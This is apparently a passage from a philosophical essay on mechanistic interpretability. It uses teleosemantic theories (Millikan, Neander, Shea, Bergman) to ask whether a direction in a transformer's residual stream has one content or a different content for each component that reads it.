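Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. In the strongest version of this intervention, accuracy on questions that require an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. The model classified sentiment and found answers in a passage almost as well as before, but it translated and summarised much worse. Its performance on maths problems fell less when it wrote out its steps, perhaps because the text then held the intermediate results.

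These removals affect all readers at once, so they don't show which readers account for the damage. A narrower experiment that varied the layer comes closer. The model needed the earlier J-lens vectors for a concept to avoid mentioning it, but needed only the later ones to name it.

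## Whether a direction has one content or one for each reader

When the early layers of GPT-2 Small predict a word that is already in the text, the unembedding raises that word's score and head 10.7 lowers it, although both read the same direction. Cases like this suggest an argument that a direction has no content of its own:

1. How its readers use a signal determines its content.
2. Different readers use the same direction differently.
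3. No reader's use counts for more than another's.
4. A direction therefore has no content apart from a particular reader.

Philosophers have disputed all three premises, though mostly for brains and animal signals. Suppose that an attention head in a transformer writes along one direction on French passages and that two neurons read that direction. One, the word neuron, raises the scores of French words. The other, the distance neuron, raises the score of "km" after a number, because French texts usually give distances in kilometres. On an eighteenth-century French text that measures distances in leagues, the word neuron's response is right but the distance neuron's is wrong. If the argument is correct, the signal means "this text is in French" for the word neuron, which is true, and "this text uses metric units" for the distance neuron, which is false.

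### Whether use determines content

Millikan's theory implies roughly this. Philosophers usually explain it with a frog that snaps at small, dark, moving things, most of which are insects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), Millikan holds that what the signal from the frog's eyes means depends on what had to be true for snapping to help the frog's ancestors survive. Food had to be there, so the signal means "frog food", even though the eyes can't detect whether something is nutritious. Many philosophers call this a consumer-based theory, but Millikan rejects the label, and in her later work she gives more weight to how signals are produced.

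Karen Neander bases content on the producer instead, so a sensory signal represents whatever the system that produces it has the function of responding to. Natural selection can't have favored a sensitivity to nutrition that the frog's eyes never had, so the frog's signal means that something small, dark and moving is there. Likewise, training tuned the attention head to French and not to units of measurement, so on a theory like Neander's the head's signal means "French" for both neurons. The neurons help explain why training kept the head's behavior, but they don't affect what the signal means.

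Paul Pietroski invented a case that supports Neander. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an inner state that responds to red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at something red. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state means that no snorf are around. But the kimu may never have seen a snorf, and if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. Millikan accepts this result, and Price defends it on the ground that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. The distance neuron is similar, since its success depends on a fact that the head does not detect.

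Producer-based content also has difficulties in a residual stream. Neander's theory covers only sensory perception, and it requires that what a signal represents can cause the signal. The last word of a line can't cause a vector that the model writes before it starts the line, so the theory doesn't apply to the rhyme words that Claude represents in advance. A reader also receives the sum of many writers' outputs. If a head writes along a direction on French text and a neuron writes along it on text in any Romance language, the same value can come from two producers with different functions, and its content depends on the writer rather than the reader.

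In a passage that Artiga quotes, Skyrms says that the informational content of signals does not require a theory based on functions, though one can be added where it applies. The probabilities of the possible states depend only on when the writer sends the signal, so they are the same for every reader that receives it. But as Shea points out in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Skyrms also counts the information that a signal carries about acts. Acts differ from reader to reader, so this part of the content still depends on the reader.

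Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, compare three concepts of representation: a state that carries information, a state that a system could use, and a state that it does use. They point out that the first concept gives no clear answer to what a state represents. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one could represent an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects or part of a texture, and by this standard it represents all three. The concept also can't explain how a state could be wrong. Someone who puts on glasses that flip the image may reach left for an object on the right, yet their visual system carries as much information as before. Similarly, if the head writes its signal on a Catalan passage, the signal becomes a little less informative about French, but by this standard it isn't false.

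Baker and colleagues don't treat any of the three concepts as the correct one, because each suits different research. Landau and Keren do take a side in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), arguing that a state's content depends partly on the downstream subsystems that use it. There is evidence that models' internal geometry becomes more similar as they grow, which other researchers had interpreted as convergence on the structure of reality. Landau and Keren reply that similarity can't establish what a state represents, because it leaves out how the state is used. They also cite a proof that larger models have more possible chance correlations between their activations and outside properties. When the researchers who proved this controlled for it, many of the reported similarities disappeared. This is a serious problem for informational content too, since a large model's directions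 may correlate with many things that no component uses.

In an earlier essay, Shea proposed a compromise that kept the role of use but added a condition on the input. As Millikan summarises his complaint in her reply, if content is simply whatever condition made past responses succeed, then citing that content can't explain why behavior succeeds. Shea therefore required simple representations to carry correlational information as well. Millikan answered that a representation's truth can explain the success of the behavior it motivates without any reference to information. She thinks information does help to explain what feeds simple representational systems, but for that purpose she prefers her own notion of "locally recurrent natural information" to Shea's correlations.

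Adding Shea's condition would rule out some contents but still leave different contents for different readers. The head's signal raises the probability that a text is in French and the probability that it uses metric units, so both contents meet the condition. Both contents of the earlier signal, "French" for one reader and "Italian" for another, also meet it, because that signal raised the probability of each from a third to a half.

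### Whether different uses give different contents

Readers can use a signal differently and still rely on the same fact. Shea's example is the approximate sense of number that people share with other animals. Activity in one part of the parietal cortex tracks how many items someone has just perceived, whether they were objects, flashes or tones. Shea imagines people who have learned to report the number of objects on a screen with button presses and the number of tones with a slider. One could say that the activity means "this many objects" for the button presses and "this many tones" for the slider.

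Shea argues that the activity simply means "this many". Another state tracks the kind of item and determines which response the number leads to. People can also judge whether they heard more tones than they saw objects, which is easier to explain if the activity has one common content than if it has a separate content for each use.

Kim Sterelny's work on decoupled representation supports a similar objection. As Shea reports, Sterelny says a representation has response breadth if it is not closely tied to a specific type of response. He treats this as a fallible sign that the representation describes rather than directs. A direction that serves many different acts would then look more like a belief than a collection of orders.

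However, a signal can have many readers without having this kind of breadth. If ten neurons read a direction and each always responds in its own fixed way, the signal is tied to those ten responses as a reflex is tied to a single movement. A belief's effects, by contrast, depend on the person's other beliefs and goals. To find out whether a direction is like a belief, we should therefore use the consistency score $\kappa$, which measures whether each reader's response depends on the rest of the stream, rather than count the readers.

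In other cases, Shea accepts that one signal has different contents for different users. A firefly's flash means roughly "receptive female here" to other fireflies. It also carries the information that a small, nutritious insect is here, which predators exploit. The predators are not part of a cooperative system, so Shea adds an example from Ulrich Stegmann in which both uses are at least partly cooperative. A chicken that sees a predator makes a distinctive call. Other chickens learn that a predator is near, and the predator learns that the chicken has seen it and could easily escape. Both sides benefit if the call prevents a pointless chase.

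The clearest example inside a single animal is a motor command that also reaches other parts of the nervous system. When the worm *C. elegans* senses pressure at its front, it makes a balancing movement by reflex. This reflex would interfere when the worm pushes itself forward, so the command to move forward also cancels it. On Shea's main reading, the command is an instruction to move and, for the stabilising mechanism, a report that the worm is about to move. On another reading he mentions, both contents are instructions, one to move forward and one for the stabilising mechanism to stay inactive. He notes that if the nervous system sends a separate copy of the command, there may be two signals with one content each. He thinks wholly separate users of one signal are rarer within an organism than between organisms.

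The two kinds of case differ in whether a single fact makes all the uses succeed when it holds and fail when it does not. The number of items is such a fact. The firefly's flash has none, because an unreceptive female would be no use to a mate but would still feed a predator. Similarly, on the eighteenth-century text the word neuron's use succeeds and the distance neuron's fails, because the text is in French but does not use metric units. A third neuron that used the signal to predict French quotation marks would rely on nearly the same fact as the word neuron, despite having a different effect. Different uses therefore give different contents for some directions and not for others. Researchers can find out which by looking for texts where one candidate fact holds and another does not.

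### Whether any reader has priority

A neuron in the brain can receive as many as 100,000 connections. Artiga considers this one of the main difficulties for theories that define representations by a sender and a receiver. He proposes using signalling games with more players. He works through a game with two senders and one receiver, which he compares to cells in the brainstem that locate a sound by combining signals from both ears. Such games show how signals can evolve and acquire functions in a network with many connections, but Artiga leaves open what determines their content. If one sender has several receivers, a theory that defines content by the receiver's success still has to specify which receiver's success determines the content.

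One could treat everything downstream of the writer as a single reader. This has some appeal for a transformer, because training rewards only the final prediction. But it can hide how the network arrives at that prediction, as Shea's discussion of a representation processed by two routes shows.

Shea's example comes from the primate visual system. One area processes colour and sends its output to an area that computes how surfaces are moving, both directly and through a third area that processes motion in small parts of the visual field. Shea simplifies the system and supposes that an animal has learned to catch a moving object. The colour signal affects the animal's reach by both routes, because neighbouring patches of the same colour probably belong to the same surface. Shea gives the signal one content, about a colour-related property of the surface, and gives the two motion areas contents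 of their own.

A consumer-based theory could instead treat the outputs of the colour area and the local-motion area as a single input to the last stage, meaning something like "an object here is moving that way". Shea objects that this content gives no insight into how the animal computes the motion, and leaves out that the system uses the colour information twice.

The predicted word in GPT-2 Small also reaches the output by two routes, directly and through head 10.7. If we treat both routes as one reader, we can measure their net effect on the word's score, but we can't see that one raises it and the other lowers it.

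Another answer is to give the unembedding priority, because every other reader affects the prediction only through it. But then the content of every signal would be which tokens' scores it raises and which it lowers. The dark signals in LLaMA2 would have almost no content, because the unembedding barely reads them, even though removing them badly damages the model's predictions. We could also count their indirect effects, but then we would again be treating everything downstream as one reader.

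Shea agrees that it is very hard to identify a single consumer for each representation in a highly connected system, but he responds by giving up the idea that consumers fix content. His theory starts from a task that the system performs reliably because evolution, learning or the task's contribution to the system's survival has stabilised it. A state represents the condition whose correlation with that state most directly explains how the system performs the task. Use still matters, because a correlation counts only if it plays a part in the system's success. The relevant use is the state's role in the whole process, and each state can have its own role.

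Landau and Keren say that Shea emphasizes the downstream consumers of representations. This is misleading, because Shea says that his case studies do not need any consumer whose outputs determine content. But they are right that his theory makes mechanistic work on language models relevant, because the theory requires knowing how a state contributes to a task. It also counts learned functions, so it does not exclude systems that never evolved.

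Shea's theory would probably still give the French direction two contents, French and metric units. To explain the distance neuron's success by French alone, we also need the fact that French texts usually use metric units, which we don't need if the explanation mentions metric units directly. But both contents would belong to the direction itself, because of the part it plays in the network. We could then accept that a direction can have more than one content and still reject the conclusion that it has none apart from a reader.

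### Whether several contents are a defect

Many philosophers would object to a theory that gives a state several contents. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, says that a theory has an indeterminacy problem if it allows several contents where science and common sense allow only one. His example is a group of neurons that steers dragonflies towards their prey, which the dragonflies catch about 95% of the time. If we assume for simplicity that dragonflies eat only mosquitoes, the neurons' activity could represent a pattern of light on the eye, a black dot, a mosquito or something nutritious. Each of these could help explain why evolution kept the neurons.

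Artiga separates two sources of the problem. The pattern of light and the mosquito are different stages of one causal chain, while being black and being nutritious are properties of the same insect. Looking at the consumer helps with the causal chain, because the dragonfly's motor system needed an insect, not a pattern of light. It does not help us choose among the insect's properties, because the motor system would also have failed its purpose if the insect had been poisonous or too large.

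Artiga also doesn't think we can solve the problem by saying that the neurons represent all these properties at once. Their content would then be something like "a black, small, nutritious, non-poisonous mosquito", which no scientist would attribute to them. He calls this the adequacy problem. To show that a theory must do more than assign a single content, he repeats Neander's example of a theory on which every mental state represents that today is Tuesday.

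Content can differ between readers without being indeterminate in this sense. A signal can mean "French" for one neuron and "metric units" for another, just as a town can be north of one city and south of another. But the content for a single reader may still be indeterminate. The distance neuron's success might depend on the text using metric units or on the author expecting the audience to know them, and making content relative to the neuron doesn't settle which.

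Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, argues that a theory can allow one state to have several contents. He calls the full set the state's indeterminacy profile, which for the frog includes both "a speck is flitting by" and "an insect is flitting by". Each content sets its own standard of correctness, and together they form what he calls a "mosaic" of norms. If a pellet flies past, the signal is right by the first standard and wrong by the second, so correctness comes in degrees and depends on the standard applied. Bergman acknowledges that philosophers usually regard truth as all or nothing, but suggests that a representation's correctness may not be the same thing as truth.

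The contents in a profile can also serve different purposes. The frog's signal is a better indicator of specks than of insects, but the frog's snap makes more sense if an insect is there. Bergman suggests this could explain why theorists disagree. Those who study how the frog feeds itself will prefer "insect", and those who study how it processes what it sees will prefer "speck". For the same reason, researchers who label a direction by the texts on which it is active might disagree with those who label it by the words it promotes.

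His defence works only if the contents complement each other. Bergman says that a profile containing both "an insect is flitting by" and its negation could not do the job. "French" and "metric units" are complementary, since both are true of most modern French texts, but "French" and "Italian" are not, because a passage in one language makes the other content false. If a signal has both of those contents, we have to say which reader each one is for, because they can't be parts of a single description. Reader-relative content is therefore hardest to avoid when readers succeed under mutually exclusive conditions.

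Bergman's version of the theory allows the frog's signal to represent an image on the frog's own retina, which he admits most theorists find implausible. He once supported his position by comparing it with vague words such as "tall", but now thinks vagueness is probably a different phenomenon. Shea accepts less indeterminacy. In an experiment on monkeys that judged the colour of moving dots, the brain activity could mean that most of the dots were red or that the moving surface was mostly red. Both contents explain the monkeys' success equally well, and Shea thinks a theory should not choose between them.

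### A shared report with separate orders

On a mixed view, a signal has the same indicative content for all its readers, but its imperative content differs from one reader to the next. When two rowers hear "Rock on the right!", both learn the same thing, but one has to pull and the other has to back water. The view is plausible because indicative content depends largely on when the writer sends the signal, which is the same for all readers, while imperative content depends on what each reader does in response.

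Shea's definitions fit this division fairly well. A signal directs the system to produce a condition if producing it helps explain the system's success. A signal describes a condition if the condition's holding helps explain that success in some way other than through the signal producing it. For example, a command to hold out the right arm also tenses muscles in the legs and pelvis, before any feedback from the arm arrives. The tensing helps the person stay upright because the arm will soon be up. It would help just as much if the signal had only detected that the arm was about to rise, so the command also describes the arm as raised.

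But a signal can prompt a response without having imperative content. Shea treats the sense of number as purely descriptive, although people act on it in many ways. He would say the same of a signal about the direction of motion, unless it led directly to a particular movement. Artiga objected that Millikan's theory gives every representation imperative content as well as descriptive content, even if the instruction is only to produce one of a range of possible responses. Shea replies that his own theory avoids this, because a long list of alternatives is unlikely to explain why a system succeeds. A direction in the residual stream whose readers all respond in ways that depend on the context may therefore have a shared descriptive content and no imperative content.

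The imperative content can also be shared if several readers' responses produce one outcome. "Turn left!" is a single order, which the two rowers carry out by doing different things. But the outcome has to be specific to the signal. All of a transformer's components help reduce the same loss, so we could interpret every signal as an order to the whole network to predict the next token well. Every direction would then have the same content, and the interpretation would not help us distinguish one direction from another. "Continue in French" would be a better candidate if the signal's readers contribute to that outcome and most other signals do not.

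Gurnee and colleagues' experiment on the vector for "France" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives limited support to the mixed view, that a direction's content is partly shared and partly specific to each reader. The model relied on the vector to answer questions about the country's capital, language and continent. These uses all succeed if the text is about France, but they lead to different answers. The experiment did not show that separate components produce these answers. The answer also depends on the question, so the vector may not specify any particular word.

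The direction for a predicted word in GPT-2 Small fits the mixed view less well. The unembedding raises the word's score in response to it and head 10.7 lowers the score, so the orders differ, as the view predicts. But the two responses mostly help on different texts, so no shared condition makes both readers succeed.

A defender of the mixed view could say that the two readers share the report "earlier layers are predicting this word". The signal carries this information to both, and it explains why the head attends to the word's earlier occurrence. But the report is true whether or not either response helps, so it can't explain why a response succeeds or fails. The readers therefore share a report only if carrying information is enough to make something a report, even when that information doesn't explain why responses succeed.

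The unembedding and the head may instead share an order, which is to give this particular word a suitable probability. McDougall and colleagues suggested that the head corrects overconfidence. If so, the unembedding could carry out the order by raising the word's score, and the head by limiting the rise. This would reverse the mixed view, because the direction would carry the same order for both readers but a different report for each. To test this, researchers could group texts by how strongly the early layers predict a repeated word, measure how often that word comes next in each group, and check whether the head moves the model's probabilities closer to those frequencies.
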